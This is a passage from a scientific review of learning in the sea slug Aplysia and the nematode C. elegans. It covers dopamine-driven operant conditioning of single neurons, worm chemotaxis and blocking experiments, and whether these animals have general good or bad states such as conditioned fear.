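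These measurements show that the changes accompany learning, but not that they cause any of it. *Changes in neuronal excitability serve as a mechanism of long-term memory* (Mozzachiodi, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2008) came closer to a causal test. The researchers first trained isolated ganglia for 15 minutes by stimulating the esophageal nerve after each ingestion pattern. A day later, the rewarded ganglia produced an average of 2.2 ingestion patterns in ten minutes, compared with 0.3 in the yoked ganglia and 0.2 in the untrained ones. The number of rejection patterns did not differ significantly, so training had not just made the network more active. B51 still burst more easily in the rewarded ganglia, at about 8 nanoamperes instead of 11.

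The experimenters then injected a single B51 neuron in untrained ganglia with cyclic AMP, the messenger that serotonin raises in the sensory neurons of the withdrawal reflex. A day later, the injected cells burst an average of four times in ten minutes, compared with once for cells that had received an inactive solution. Although the experimenters had altered only B51, the network now recruited it more often. They used its bursts as a measure of ingestion patterns because the two closely coincide. The result supports the claim that a change in one neuron can produce part of the learned behaviour, but it does not show how large a part.

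B51 becomes more excitable as a whole, so it responds more to excitation from any source. In the withdrawal reflex, by contrast, most of the evidence concerns particular synapses that grow stronger.

### One neuron and a puff of dopamine

The increased excitability might still have come from outside B51, for example from other neurons that kept sending it an altered signal. To rule this out, Byrne's laboratory took B51 neurons from untrained slugs and grew each one alone in a dish.

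The procedure adapts the training to a single neuron. The experimenter injects enough current to make the neuron burst, in place of a bite, and releases dopamine onto it from a fine glass electrode for six seconds, in place of food. Dopamine is the likely reward signal, since the branch of the esophageal nerve that signals food is rich in dopamine-containing fibres, and a drug that blocks dopamine receptors prevents the same kind of learning in isolated ganglia. Each neuron went through seven bursts in ten minutes. Some neurons received dopamine immediately after each burst, and others received it 40 seconds later.

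Only immediate dopamine made the neuron easier to excite. As with training in the living slug, the neuron needed less current to burst and its input resistance rose. Mozzachiodi and colleagues found that the changes last. A day after training, the current needed had fallen by 63 per cent in the neurons that received immediate dopamine and risen by 12 per cent in the others. Each group had only four neurons, but the results from the isolated cell, the isolated ganglia and the whole animal were all in the same direction.

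In *Molecular mechanisms underlying a cellular analogue of operant reward learning* (2008), Lorenzetti, Baxter and Byrne used the isolated neuron to work out how a cell could detect that dopamine had followed its own activity. The cell learns only when two chemical signals combine. Dopamine binds to a receptor that probably starts the same chain as serotonin does in the withdrawal reflex, from adenylyl cyclase through cyclic AMP to protein kinase A. Calcium enters the neuron during a burst of activity and activates another enzyme, protein kinase C. Blocking either kinase prevented the learning.

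The two pathways might act in parallel on the same target, or one might feed into the other. Lorenzetti and colleagues found that injecting cyclic AMP changed the neuron just as training did, even with protein kinase C blocked, so protein kinase C does not act after cyclic AMP. Activating protein kinase C with a drug also changed the neuron as training did, but not when they blocked the action of cyclic AMP. Protein kinase C therefore acts earlier in the chain and helps to raise cyclic AMP. The researchers also saw the same change when they combined a dose of the drug too weak to have an effect with puffs of dopamine that had no effect without bursts.

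The simplest explanation is that both signals converge on adenylyl cyclase. A burst alone or dopamine alone produces too little cyclic AMP, but together they produce enough to cross a threshold. B51 contains a form of adenylyl cyclase that closely resembles one known to respond to protein kinase C. Lorenzetti and colleagues inferred the rise in B51's cyclic AMP from a chemical change to CREB1, a protein also involved in long-term sensitization. They did not measure cyclic AMP directly, so convergence on adenylyl cyclase is likely but not proven.

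If this is right, adenylyl cyclase detects the coincidence whether a slug is learning from a shock or a reward, although the form of the enzyme differs. In rats, learning to work for food also depends on dopamine receptors of the same general type and on protein kinase A, in a brain region called the nucleus accumbens.

Dopamine probably carries the food signal in classical conditioning as well, but after that training B51 needs more current to burst, rather than less as it does after operant conditioning. Brembs, Baxter and Byrne (2004), in *Extending In Vitro Conditioning in Aplysia to Analyze Operant and Classical Processes*, had already adapted the isolated ganglia to compare the two forms of learning in one preparation. Lorenzetti and colleagues suggest that in classical conditioning dopamine interacts with a transmitter released by the lip pathway, rather than with the neuron's own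 activity. A less excitable B51 might help a slug save its extra bites for when something touches its lips, but that is a guess. Either way, the effect of the reward signal on a neuron depends on what else is happening there.

It is also unknown whether this dopamine signal carries a prediction error. The experiments described here used the same reward strength every time and did not compare expected rewards with unexpected ones. For Schroeder, who requires a reward signal to follow the rules of reinforcement learning theory, that comparison would matter more than the presence of dopamine.

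### The rest of the network

B51 is one of many neurons that control feeding, and Byrne's group never claimed it holds the whole memory. In *Neuronal population activity dynamics reveal a low-dimensional signature of operant learning*, Costa, Baxter and Byrne (2022) looked for changes across the network. They stained isolated ganglia with a dye whose light absorption changes with a neuron's voltage, and filmed about 100 neurons at once. About a third were active. Seven preparations received pulses to the esophageal nerve after each ingestion pattern, and each had a yoked partner.

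Neurons continued to fire together more in the rewarded ganglia than in the yoked ones, although reward did not change how much they fired overall. Costa and colleagues then used a statistical method to identify groups of neurons whose activity rose and fell together. They found two, which together accounted for about three quarters of the recorded activity. One group was active during protraction and the other during retraction, even though the analysis used no information about the movements. After rewarded training, the retraction group peaked slightly earlier in the cycle, while the protraction group showed no significant shift.

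Costa and colleagues connect this difference to the problem of credit assignment. Any system that learns from outcomes, including a computer program, must determine which of its parts to change after a success. In their training, the reward came as retraction ended, so the retraction neurons had been active most recently. A rule that changes whatever was active just before the reward would change them most. Similarly, dopamine that arrives 40 seconds late has no effect on the isolated B51 neuron. However, the shift in timing was small, and with seven pairs the study might have missed a change in the protraction neurons.

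Other evidence suggests that operant training changes neurons that start the cycle. It strengthens the electrical connections between B63 and two other neurons, B30 and B65. According to Nargeot and Simmers, learning can also make the slug's normally irregular bites more regular. These changes could help explain why rewarded slugs bite more often, while the change in B51 helps explain why the bites serve to take food in. Nobody has yet worked out how much each change contributes to the behaviour of a living slug.

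### Does a cell in a dish have a reward?

If a burst of firing counts as behaviour, the isolated neuron meets the minimal definition of reinforcement. When dopamine follows its bursts, the neuron bursts more readily for at least a day afterwards. Someone who defines a positive state as whatever strengthens the behaviour that led to it therefore seems committed to saying that a single cell can have positive states.

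This procedure models operant conditioning only because B51's bursts accompany ingestion in a slug. A slug produces its own bites, but here the experimenter produces both the burst and the dopamine. An observer who didn't know what B51 does in the animal might just as well call the procedure classical conditioning. One could therefore object that it isn't really operant conditioning, but this objection has limited force. An engineer could presumably make the dopamine depend on bursts that a neuron produces spontaneously, and few people would change their minds about the cell as a result.

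A better reply is that the neuron is only one component of the slug's reward learning. When a slug bites, the radula catches some seaweed, the esophageal nerve signals that food has arrived, and the extra bites that follow bring more food. The isolated neuron gets no food, and bursting more often does not help keep it alive. Prinz's positive marker is a command to get more of something, and a neuron connected to nothing has no means of getting it. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the dopamine is good for B51, because the isolated neuron has no goal that further bursts could serve and no body for which things could go well or badly.

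The reply is convincing about the cell, but accepting it means granting that reinforcement in the minimal sense is not enough for valence. A defender of the definition then has to say what the rest of the slug adds. If it adds valence by having a body that needs food, the slug has valence and the neuron does not. It is less clear whether the slug has valence if that requires representing the reward as something good. A more excitable B51 makes biting more likely but does not encode the result of biting, so this change on its own would give the slug only a habit.

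Nargeot and Simmers describe the slug's feeding as goal-directed, by which they mean that its movements serve to find food. They do not mean that slugs have passed the test in which rats stop working for a reward that has become worthless. That test would be hard to run on biting, because hunger affects feeding directly, and a full slug would probably bite less whatever it had learned. Experimenters would need to reward an action unrelated to eating, then see whether a full slug still performed it.

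## What can a nematode with 302 neurons learn, and how?

*Nematode mind* (Zwoinska, Paida and colleagues, 2025) reports that few people believed the worm could learn when biologists published the first complete map of its nervous system. Later experiments showed that it learns about smells, tastes and harmful bacteria, among other things. The worm's neurons are far smaller than the slug's, so experimenters rarely train a worm while recording from a known cell with an electrode. They usually train a hundred or more worms together, then count how many go to each place. Worms are also transparent and easy to alter genetically, which lets researchers watch chosen neurons at work or switch them on and off.

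### Steering by smell

A worm crawls forward in runs. It ends a run by backing up, which is called a reversal, or by folding its body into a sharp turn, and then sets off in a new, largely random direction. It reverses and turns less often when an attractive smell is getting stronger, and more often when the smell is fading. Runs towards the source therefore last longer than runs away from it, so the worm gradually gets closer. Biologists call this a biased random walk, and the worm can do it without knowing where the smell comes from.

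Worms also steer in other ways, such as curving gradually towards a smell during a run. *Olfactory learning and navigation behavior of C. elegans*, a 2023 conference abstract, points out that a change in where worms end up does not show which kind of steering has changed. A later paper, *Navigation strategies in Caenorhabditis elegans are differentially altered by learning*, states in its title that learning affects these strategies differently.

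Most experiments measure only where the worms end up. Cho, Brueggemann and colleagues (2016), in *Parallel encoding of sensory history and behavioral preference*, placed 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a square plate. On one side they put drops of butanone, an odour that worms like, and on the other side drops of plain alcohol. Both spots also contained a chemical that paralyses worms on arrival, so a worm could not change its mind. After an hour or two, Cho and colleagues counted the worms and calculated a chemotaxis index:

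chemotaxis index = (worms on the odour side − worms on the control side) ÷ (all worms that left the start)

Suppose 150 untrained worms leave the start, and 115 go to the odour side, 10 go to the control side and 25 stay in between. The index is (115 − 10) ÷ 150, or 0.70. After training, another 150 worms leave the start, and the counts are 55, 40 and 55. The index is (55 − 40) ÷ 150, or 0.10. It would be 1 if every worm went to the odour side and −1 if every worm went to the control side. The trained worms in this example have lost most of their attraction to the odour, but they do not avoid it, because avoidance would give a negative index.

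The index describes a group, so a value near zero could mean that every worm is indifferent, or that some like the odour and others dislike it. Laboratories also calculate it in different ways. Some divide by all the worms on the plate, including any that never left the start, so training that only made worms sluggish would bring the index closer to zero. The index is therefore hard to interpret without a control group tested in the same way.

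### Taps, vibration and light

The first clear evidence of learning in the worm came from touch. In 1990 Rankin, Beck and Chiba reported that a worm backs up when someone taps its dish, and that it backs up less as the taps continue, a decline called habituation. A strong stimulus restored the response, so the worms were not simply tired. The researchers also found sensitization, and some habituation was still present a day later.

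Habituation in the worm depends partly on whether food is present. Mutants that make too little dopamine habituate to taps faster than normal worms (McMillen and Chew, 2024, *Neural mechanisms of dopamine function in learning and memory in Caenorhabditis elegans*). On food, mutants without the dopamine receptor DOP-1 also habituate faster than normal worms, at about the rate of normal worms off food. Dopamine therefore seems to keep a feeding worm responsive to touch for longer.

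In *Association of Two Opposing Responses*, Pribic, Black and colleagues (2022) tried to train worms to associate two stimuli that make them move in opposite directions. Vibration normally makes a worm back up, and blue light makes it move forward. In each of five trials, one minute apart, the researchers vibrated the dish for five seconds and turned on the light for the last three. When they later vibrated the dish without the light, the trained worms spent more time standing still, although the researchers had expected the pairing to strengthen the backward movement.

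Pausing was a new response to the vibration, whereas alpha conditioning in *Aplysia* strengthens a response the slug already gives to touch. The control groups received vibration alone, light alone or neither. No group received both stimuli well apart in time, so the experiment does not fully distinguish the effect of pairing from the combined effect of two disturbing stimuli. Worms that had received vibration alone also paused more in the test ten minutes after training.

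### Food, hunger and the cues that go with them

Most experiments on associative learning in the worm use food or hunger as the unconditioned stimulus. The review *An elegant mind* lists smells, tastes, temperatures and oxygen levels among the cues worms can learn about.

Salt was one of the first cues studied. Worms normally approach it, but after a period with salt and no food they approach it less or avoid it. Cho and colleagues describe earlier work in which worms learned over about 90 minutes to move towards the salt concentration at which they had been fed. They moved up or down a gradient to reach it, depending on where they started.

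The evidence on temperature is less consistent. Early experiments found that worms raised with food at 16, 20 or 25 °C later moved to that temperature and stayed there, while worms that had been starved at a temperature avoided it. However, *Appetitive Olfactory Learning and Long-Term Associative Memory in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Nishijima and Maruyama, 2017) cites two later studies that failed to find a lasting association between temperature and food. Worms do acquire temperature preferences, but these may simply reflect the temperature they have been living at, whether or not they were fed there.

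The evidence that pairing matters is stronger for smells. In *Inversion of pheromone preference optimizes foraging in C. elegans*, Dal Bello, Pérez-Escudero and colleagues (2021) studied the pheromones that worms release and use to detect each other. They kept worms for five hours with or without food, and with or without added pheromones, then tested whether the worms approached the pheromones. The table shows the average chemotaxis index for each group.

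| | Pheromones added | No pheromones added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| No food | −0.15 | −0.02 |

Neither hunger nor exposure to pheromones explains this pattern on its own. Hungry worms avoided the pheromones only if they had smelled them while hungry, and fed worms approached them only if they had smelled them while feeding. The experiment had only three or four repeats of each condition. The groups without added pheromones also had to live at lower density, because crowded worms produce their own.

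This learning could be useful in nature. Worms that left a shrinking patch of food in the first three hours headed towards the pheromones, which at that stage could lead them to other patches where worms were still feeding. Worms that left later avoided the pheromones, which by then were more likely to mark a patch that had run out.

Worms can also lose interest in a smell without associating it with anything. In *Odor-dependent temporal dynamics in Caenorhabitis elegans adaptation and aversive learning behavior*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018) distinguish two stages when a worm smells an odour without food. After about half an hour, its attraction weakens briefly, which they call adaptation. After about an hour, it forms a longer-lasting association between the odour and hunger. Different mutations affect the two stages. One mutant skipped the early decline but still lost its attraction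 later, while another remained attracted after two hours.

Choi and colleagues then tracked worms' responses to 13 odours over two hours. The response that changed fastest reached half of its total change by 76 minutes, while the slowest took about 106 minutes. The timing matched the movement of an enzyme inside the AWC neurons, which detect most of these odours.

### How hunger changes the response to a smell

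That enzyme is EGL-4, a kinase like the slug's protein kinase A. Cho and colleagues worked out how hunger affects it. They kept worms in liquid with butanone and no food for 90 minutes, which removed their attraction to the odour. They then looked for the neurons that had to be active during this treatment.

To do this, they gave chosen neurons a channel from fruit flies that silences a cell when histamine is present. They added histamine only during training, so the neurons worked normally in the test. Silencing one set of neurons almost abolished the learning. The set included AIA, a pair of interneurons that receive signals from many sensory neurons and send signals back to AWC. Silencing several other partners of AWC had no effect.

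The signal from AIA to AWC is probably INS-1, one of more than 40 insulin-like molecules in the worm. Mutants without INS-1 did not learn to lose their attraction to butanone, but they did learn when researchers restored its gene in AIA. AGE-1 is a protein that relays insulin signals inside cells. Mutants with a weakened form of it also failed to learn, unless researchers restored the normal gene in AWC.

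During training, EGL-4 moves from the main body of the AWC cell into the nucleus, where it changes which genes the cell uses. When AIA was silenced or AGE-1 was weakened, EGL-4 did not build up in the nucleus and the worms did not learn. The likely sequence is therefore that AIA responds to the lack of food by releasing insulin. If AWC has also been detecting butanone, EGL-4 then enters its nucleus, and AWC later has less influence on the worm's movements.

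Some steps in this sequence are uncertain. In the histamine experiments, learning failed only when the set of neurons that included AIA was silenced, and silencing AIA alone was not enough. A different method, which silenced AIA permanently with little effect on other cells, did prevent learning. Cho and colleagues therefore refer to "the AIA circuit" and accept that at least one other neuron may contribute. They suggest that the circuit senses hunger, but they did not record its activity during training.

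To find out how AWC had changed, the researchers first measured its response to butanone. After training, it took about ten times as much of the odour to affect the neuron. This shift cannot by itself explain the lost attraction, because it also occurred in worms that could not learn and in worms given butanone with food, which makes them like the odour more. The change in sensitivity therefore reflects heavy exposure to butanone, whether or not the worm was fed at the time.

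Cho and colleagues found that the learned preference still appeared when they bypassed the worm's sense of smell. An attractive odour normally quietens the AWC neuron. When the odour disappears, AWC becomes more active, which makes the worm reverse. They added a light-sensitive channel to AWC so that blue light would activate it directly. The light made untrained worms reverse more. It did not have this effect on worms trained with butanone and hunger, while worms trained with butanone and food reversed more than untrained worms did.

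This helps explain the change in steering. An untrained worm tends to reverse and turn when it moves away from butanone, which keeps it near the source. After butanone has been paired with hunger, the worm no longer reverses when it loses the smell. Pairing butanone with food instead makes these reversals more frequent than before training.

Learning with hunger requires the AIA circuit, but silencing that circuit did not affect learning with food, so the two are not simply the same process in opposite directions. Cho and colleagues suggest that the AIM neurons may carry the food signal. When they activated AIB, an interneuron that receives signals from AWC, trained and untrained worms reversed equally often. The change produced by learning must therefore occur before AIB or on a parallel path, and it most likely affects what AWC releases at its synapses.

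In both the worm and the slug, a signal from elsewhere can change the effect of the sensory neuron that detected the cue. In the slug's withdrawal reflex, the signal is serotonin released after a shock, and the timing of the touch matters to within about half a second. In the worm, an insulin signal builds up over an hour or more of starvation. "Pairing" in these worm experiments usually means that a smell and hunger overlapped for a long time, not that one came just before the other.

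### Harmful bacteria, serotonin and dopamine

Some of the bacteria that worms eat can make them ill. In 2005 Zhang, Lu and Bargmann tested whether worms learn to avoid such bacteria, using a tiny eight-armed maze in which a worm could choose between the smells of different bacteria. As *Microfluidic Approaches for Manipulating, Imaging, and Screening C. elegans* describes, worms that had encountered harmful bacteria learned within a few hours to avoid their smell, and became more attracted to the smell of familiar harmless ones.

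This learning depends on serotonin from a pair of sensory neurons called ADF. Zhang, Lu and Bargmann found that infection raised serotonin in these neurons, and suggested that the rise might act as the negative reinforcer. They used "negative reinforcer" as Prinz does, to mean something that punishes, although their worms learned about a smell rather than the result of a particular action. If they are right, serotonin helps signal harm in both the worm and the slug.

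Dopamine is harder to assign to either reward or harm. Only eight of the hermaphrodite's neurons make it, and all eight respond to touch, including the touch of bacteria. *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Muralidhara and Hardege, 2025) reports that dopamine receptors are nevertheless widespread. Some raise cyclic AMP, the messenger involved in learning in *Aplysia*, and others lower it. According to McMillen and Chew, worms need normal dopamine production to associate butanone with food. They also need it for one form of learned avoidance of bacteria, so dopamine is not simply a reward signal.

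Much of this evidence comes from mutants that make too little dopamine throughout their lives. Unlike normal worms, these mutants do not slow down when they reach food or search a small area for more of it. A mutant that does badly after training may have learned less, or it may have moved or sensed its surroundings differently during training or testing. Silencing neurons only during training, as Cho and colleagues did with AIA, gives stronger evidence about learning.

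### A dispute over inherited avoidance

Worms may be able to pass on what they learn to their descendants. In 2019 Coleen Murphy's laboratory at Princeton reported that after worms learned to avoid the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, the next four generations avoided it without having been exposed to it. The proposed carriers are small RNA molecules, which cells use to reduce the activity of genes.

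Craig Hunter's laboratory at Harvard tried to repeat the result and found avoidance in the first generation of offspring but not in the second. Avoidance in the first generation is weaker evidence of inheritance because those offspring were already developing inside their mothers during the exposure. Murphy's group attributed the failure to differences in method. A third laboratory, led by Andrés Vidal-Gadea, then reported avoidance in the second generation. In a 2025 article, Zwoinska and colleagues cite inherited avoidance without treating it as disputed.

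Some skilled laboratories can reproduce inherited avoidance of harmful bacteria and others cannot, so the effect may be real but sensitive to details that nobody has fully identified. The dispute does not affect the evidence that individual worms learn to avoid these bacteria. Even if worms can inherit the avoidance, that would not show that the descendants had learned anything themselves.

Zwoinska and colleagues tested the related claim that the small-RNA system helps a worm learn during its own life. Earlier work had found that mutants without the protein NRDE-3, which carries small RNAs, were worse at associating butanone with hunger. Zwoinska's group used a different bacterial diet and saw only a trend in the same direction, and the mutants' learning with food did not decline.

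### Short and long memory

Like the slug, the worm remembers longer when training comes in separate sessions. Nishijima and Maruyama trained worms without food because food provides smell, taste and touch at once and strongly affects how worms move, which makes associative learning hard to tell from other changes. They used 1-nonanol, a chemical whose smell worms avoid, as the conditioned stimulus, and potassium chloride, a salt that worms are attracted to, as the unconditioned one. In each trial, they exposed worms to the smell for about ten seconds, then briefly dipped them in the salt solution.

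After eight trials without a break, worms no longer avoided the smell. With ten-minute breaks between trials, they approached it. Control worms, which received the smell and the salt two minutes apart, behaved like untrained worms. Because both groups received the same stimuli, the difference in their behavior is good evidence of classical conditioning, which here did not depend on a long period of hunger.

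The memory faded within six hours when the worms were trained without breaks, but lasted longer when they were trained with breaks. Drugs that reduce RNA or protein production weakened only the longer-lasting memory. So did a mutation in the worm's version of CREB, the protein that helps switch on genes for long-term memory in *Aplysia*. When Nishijima and Maruyama later exposed trained worms to the smell repeatedly without the salt, the learned response weakened, an effect psychologists call extinction.

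Short-term and long-term memory seem to occupy different parts of the nervous system. Zwoinska and colleagues cite work in which the AWC neurons and certain interneurons held the short-term memory of butanone, while only neurons further from the senses held the long-term memory. A worm therefore probably does not store a lasting memory of a smell in the change in AWC's output. AIM, the possible source of the food signal, also takes part in long-term learning with food. No experiment described here traces a long-term memory from those neurons to the worm's movements as closely as Cho and colleagues traced the short-term one.

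### Can one cue block another?

In the 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin found that an animal learns less about a new cue if a familiar one already predicts the outcome, an effect he called blocking. For example, if a rat learns that a tone comes before a shock, and then receives the tone and a light together before the same shock, it learns little about the light, even though the light and shock have been paired. This suggested that animals learn when an outcome surprises them, and not just when two events occur together.

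The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 expresses this idea as an equation:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the link between a cue and the outcome, and ΔV is how much it changes in one trial. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present. The numbers α and β set the speed of learning. The part in brackets, λ − ΣV, is a prediction error. If λ is 1 and the tone has already reached 0.8, only 0.2 remains when the light appears, so the light gains a fifth of what it would have gained alone.

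Merritt, Melkis and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Mutants Suggests Kamin Blocking in C. elegans*, reported the first evidence of blocking in the worm. They starved one group of worms for an hour with a salt, ammonium chloride, and then for a second hour with both the salt and benzaldehyde, which smells of almonds. They starved another group for two hours with no salt, adding benzaldehyde in the second hour. The first group learned significantly less about benzaldehyde. When the researchers reversed the cues, training with benzaldehyde first reduced learning about the salt. In both cases, the worms still learned something about the second cue, whereas in rodents blocking often prevents that learning altogether.

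The change of plates might have been a simpler explanation, because the worms learned about benzaldehyde on a salty plate but were tested on one without salt, and worms sometimes remember better in the surroundings where they learned. To check this, Merritt and colleagues added salt to the test plate. This restored the response to benzaldehyde in worms that had been exposed to the two cues together from the start, but not in worms that had been exposed to salt first. The earlier hour with salt therefore had an effect of its own.

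Other results make it doubtful that this effect depends on prediction. Mutants that showed no sign of learning about the salt still showed blocking. If they had not linked salt with hunger, the salt could not have made hunger less surprising. In normal worms that showed blocking, EGL-4 still entered the AWC nucleus, as it does when worms learn about benzaldehyde. Merritt and colleagues conclude that the worms may form the memory of benzaldehyde but fail to use it. However, they examined EGL-4 in only eight or nine worms per group, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

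The mutants may instead have stored the link between salt and hunger but been unable to act on it, a possibility Merritt and colleagues also consider. Every worm also starved throughout the experiment, and no group first encountered the salt with food, so two hours of salt might interfere with the response to benzaldehyde whether or not the salt predicts hunger. The results show that one cue can reduce the effect of learning about another, but not that the worm computes a prediction error.

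### Mazes and operant conditioning

All the learning described so far concerns cues. The best evidence for operant conditioning in the worm comes from mazes. In an early study, Qin and Wheeler put worms at the foot of a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. The worms reached the food faster with each trial. But the food was there in every trial, so its smell could have guided them, and they might also have moved faster for other reasons.

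*How many neurons does it take to tell left from right?*, a commentary by Al‐Asmar and Pérez‐Escudero (2022), describes an experiment by Gourgou and colleagues in which each worm had one training trial in a maze with food in the left or right arm. The researchers then moved the worms that found the food to a clean maze without food or chemical cues, and more than 70 per cent chose the arm on the same side as before. When the first maze contained no food, worms chose the two arms of the second equally often. The memory lasted less than five minutes.

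The worms turned slightly towards one side throughout the second trial, which brought them to the wall on that side and then into the correct arm, so they did not need to recognise the junction or know where they were. In a model based on the worm's wiring, strengthening a single connection was enough to produce this bias. However, a worm crawls on its side, so its left and right are its belly and back, and these swap if it flips over. About half the worms flipped between the two trials, and these worms still chose the correct side. Under the simple model they should have gone the wrong way, and Al‐Asmar and Pérez‐Escudero regard this as unsolved.

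Learning in the maze also depends on dopamine. McMillen and Chew report that worms without the DOP-3 receptor were worse at finding the food and at choosing the correct arm afterwards. Because these mutants also had trouble in the first trial, their poor choices in the second are not clear evidence of a memory problem. Gourgou's group acknowledges in *A maze platform for the assessment of Caenorhabditis elegans behavior and learning* that its method cannot easily separate memory formation from retrieval.

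Researchers dispute whether this is operant conditioning. The worm turned, found food and then tended to turn the same way again, which fits the definition. But *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* argues that one trial is unlikely to condition a whole sequence of movements, and that the worm more likely keeps a plan of action in working memory, the short-term store an animal uses during a task. It notes that three quarters of the 71 per cent that chose the correct side also repeated their earlier choice between crawling along the floor and along the wall. A plan could explain this repetition, but so could a brief bias in the worm's movements, which seems the more modest explanation.

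Neither account rules out a form of classical conditioning. While turning, a worm senses the bend of its own body and the touch of the wall shortly before it gets the food. It may have learned about those sensations rather than about the result of turning. The experiment also had no yoked control.

Researchers have the tools for a stricter test. *Closed-loop targeted optogenetic stimulation of C. elegans populations* (2021) describes a system that tracks many worms at once and shines light on chosen neurons when a worm begins to turn. Its developers used it to study reactions to touch, not learning. By targeting a suitable neuron, an experimenter could reward bends towards the belly in some worms and towards the back in others, while yoked worms received the same flashes at the same times, whichever way they bent. *High-throughput automated methods for classical and operant conditioning of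 Drosophila larvae* describes a similar experiment in fruit fly larvae, which came to prefer bending to one side after light activated their reward neurons.

The test might be harder in worms. The existing system gave each worm about one flash every six and a half minutes, but the memory in the maze lasted less than five minutes. The slugs in the biting experiment received about 26 rewards in ten minutes. Experimenters would probably need to reward something worms do more often, such as small head movements.

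Until someone shows operant conditioning in the worm under these conditions, it is not a clear counterexample to Prinz's definition, and that part of the argument depends on evidence from the slug.

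## Do these animals have a general good or bad state, or only altered reflexes?

Most of the learning described so far changed a single response. The slug withdrew its gill further or bit more often, and the worm moved towards a smell or away from it. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away by reflex, but for some time afterwards also guards the hand, startles easily, loses interest in dinner and keeps away from the stove. One bad state seems to produce all of these changes. If a worm or a slug has a state like that, it more plausibly represents some events as bad, because a reflex can grow stronger without the animal representing anything as good or bad.

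In this report, a central evaluative state is a single internal condition that reflects how well or badly things are going for the animal and adjusts many behaviours at once. In 2014 the neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs proposed four behavioural signs of an emotional state in an animal. The state outlasts its cause (persistence), and a stronger cause produces a stronger response (scalability). It is positive or negative (valence), and it changes how the animal responds to unrelated things (generalization). Motivational trade-offs are a further kind of evidence, since an animal that balances a harm against a reward may be comparing them on one internal scale.

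### Conditioned fear in Aplysia

In 1981 Walters, Carew and Kandel reported the best evidence for a general good or bad state in *Aplysia*. The conditioned stimulus was shrimp extract, which slugs can detect in the water, and the unconditioned stimulus was a shock to the head. Some slugs received the two together and others separately. *Aplysia* learns this association after about five trials, according to *Fear conditioning in invertebrates*.

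After training, the extract strengthened four defensive responses in the slugs that had received the pairing. They withdrew the head and the siphon more strongly, released ink more readily, and crawled away faster from a disturbance. They also ate less when the extract was present. Similarly, a rat that hears a tone previously paired with shocks startles more at a loud noise and stops working for food.

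Here one cue changed five behaviours, weakening feeding and strengthening the other four, whereas in touch conditioning of the gill reflex the trained cue strengthened a response it already produced. This learning also has a clearer use in the sea. Walters (1991), in *A Functional, Cellular, and Evolutionary Model of Nociceptive Plasticity in Aplysia*, points out that each touch neuron covers a small patch of skin, so a second attack may well miss the patch that received the warning. A chemical in the water can warn the animal before anything touches it.

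In a 1983 essay for psychiatrists, Kandel proposed the slug as a model of human anxiety. He compared conditioned fear with anticipatory anxiety, which occurs in response to a signal of danger, and long-term sensitization with chronic anxiety, which persists without one. He suggested that presynaptic facilitation, the increase in transmitter release from sensory neurons, underlies both. The comparison works well for behaviour, and perhaps for some of the molecules. But people with anxiety mainly complain of dread, and none of these experiments bears on whether a slug feels anything like it.

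The 1981 result also has a simpler explanation. A shock to the head sets off defensive responses without any training. Pairing might therefore have connected the extract to the circuit for each response separately, in which case the slug acquired five altered responses and no general state. Alternatively, the extract might have come to trigger the release of serotonin or another neuromodulator that reaches all of these circuits. That would be a shared state, though possibly a very simple one. Researchers could check by presenting the extract repeatedly without shock while testing only one defence. If that defence returned to normal and the others stayed strong, the slug must have stored the changes separately.

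A second experiment would test whether the state can reinforce an action. In 1948 the psychologist Neal Miller showed that rats would learn to turn a wheel to escape a compartment where they had earlier received shocks, even though he had turned the shocks off. The rats' fear was apparently bad enough to train a new action. If slugs learned an action because it removed the shrimp extract, their state would fit Prinz's description of a negative valence marker much better. The 1981 experiment showed that the extract changes slugs' behavior, but not that slugs learn to remove it.

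### Defences that change separately

Walters reviews several experiments in which a treatment did not strengthen all of the slug's defences, as an increase in a single, general state of fear should. In one, 45 seconds of strong shocks to one side of the tail made the slug withdraw its siphon more strongly for a week or longer, but mainly when it was tested near the shocked site. The treatment was too short to cause lasting sensitization over the whole body.

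Strong shocks can also change the type of response. After a strong shock to a nerve from the head, the siphon constricted in response to a weak stimulus to the middle of the body that had previously made it flare. A shock to a nerve from the tail had the opposite effect. Strong shocks can also weaken withdrawal for between one and fifteen minutes, roughly how long the slug spends crawling away. Walters suggests this is because a slug cannot crawl well while pulling in its body. Part of this weakening comes from a neuron that releases FMRFamide, a small protein-like molecule that reduces transmitter release from the siphon's sensory neurons. Serotonin increases release from the same cells.

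These findings rule out the single dial, but they are compatible with a more complicated central state. A rat may freeze at one moment and run the next while frightened throughout. Walters groups the slug's reactions into phases of injury detection, escape and recuperation. After several minutes of escape, an injured slug stops, in a crevice if it can find one, and contracts into a tight ball. If the injury is severe, it may hardly move for days. When touched during this time, it withdraws more strongly than usual, especially if the touch is near the wound. Walters presumes that the slug also suppresses feeding and mating while it heals.

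An animal that lies still, guards a wound and stops eating seems more likely to be in a general bad state than one whose gill withdraws a little further. However, Walters notes that biologists know little about how injury suppresses other behaviours. Some of the signals may be substances that leak from damaged cells into the blood. If so, the change could spread through the body without any part of the nervous system assessing how badly the animal was doing.

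### The shocked worm

Biologists have not yet demonstrated conditioned fear in *C. elegans*. *Fear conditioning in invertebrates* explains that the usual training with hunger teaches a worm about missing food rather than bodily harm. One experiment did pair an attractive odour, 1-propanol, with acid that worms innately avoid, and the worms later avoided the odour. The test measured only where the worms went, so it does not show whether the odour changed their other behaviour, as shrimp extract does in the slug.

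The most direct claim about fear in the worm comes from a study that did not involve learning, *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response* (Tee, Young and colleagues, 2023). The researchers placed worms on a small patch of bacteria and passed an alternating current through the dish. At 30 volts, the worms sped up from about 0.1 millimetres a second to 0.2–0.3 and left the food. A five-second shock kept them moving fast for about a minute and a half. At 75 volts, most worms slowed down during the shock and sped up when it ended. After 45 seconds at this voltage, they stayed fast for more than two minutes.

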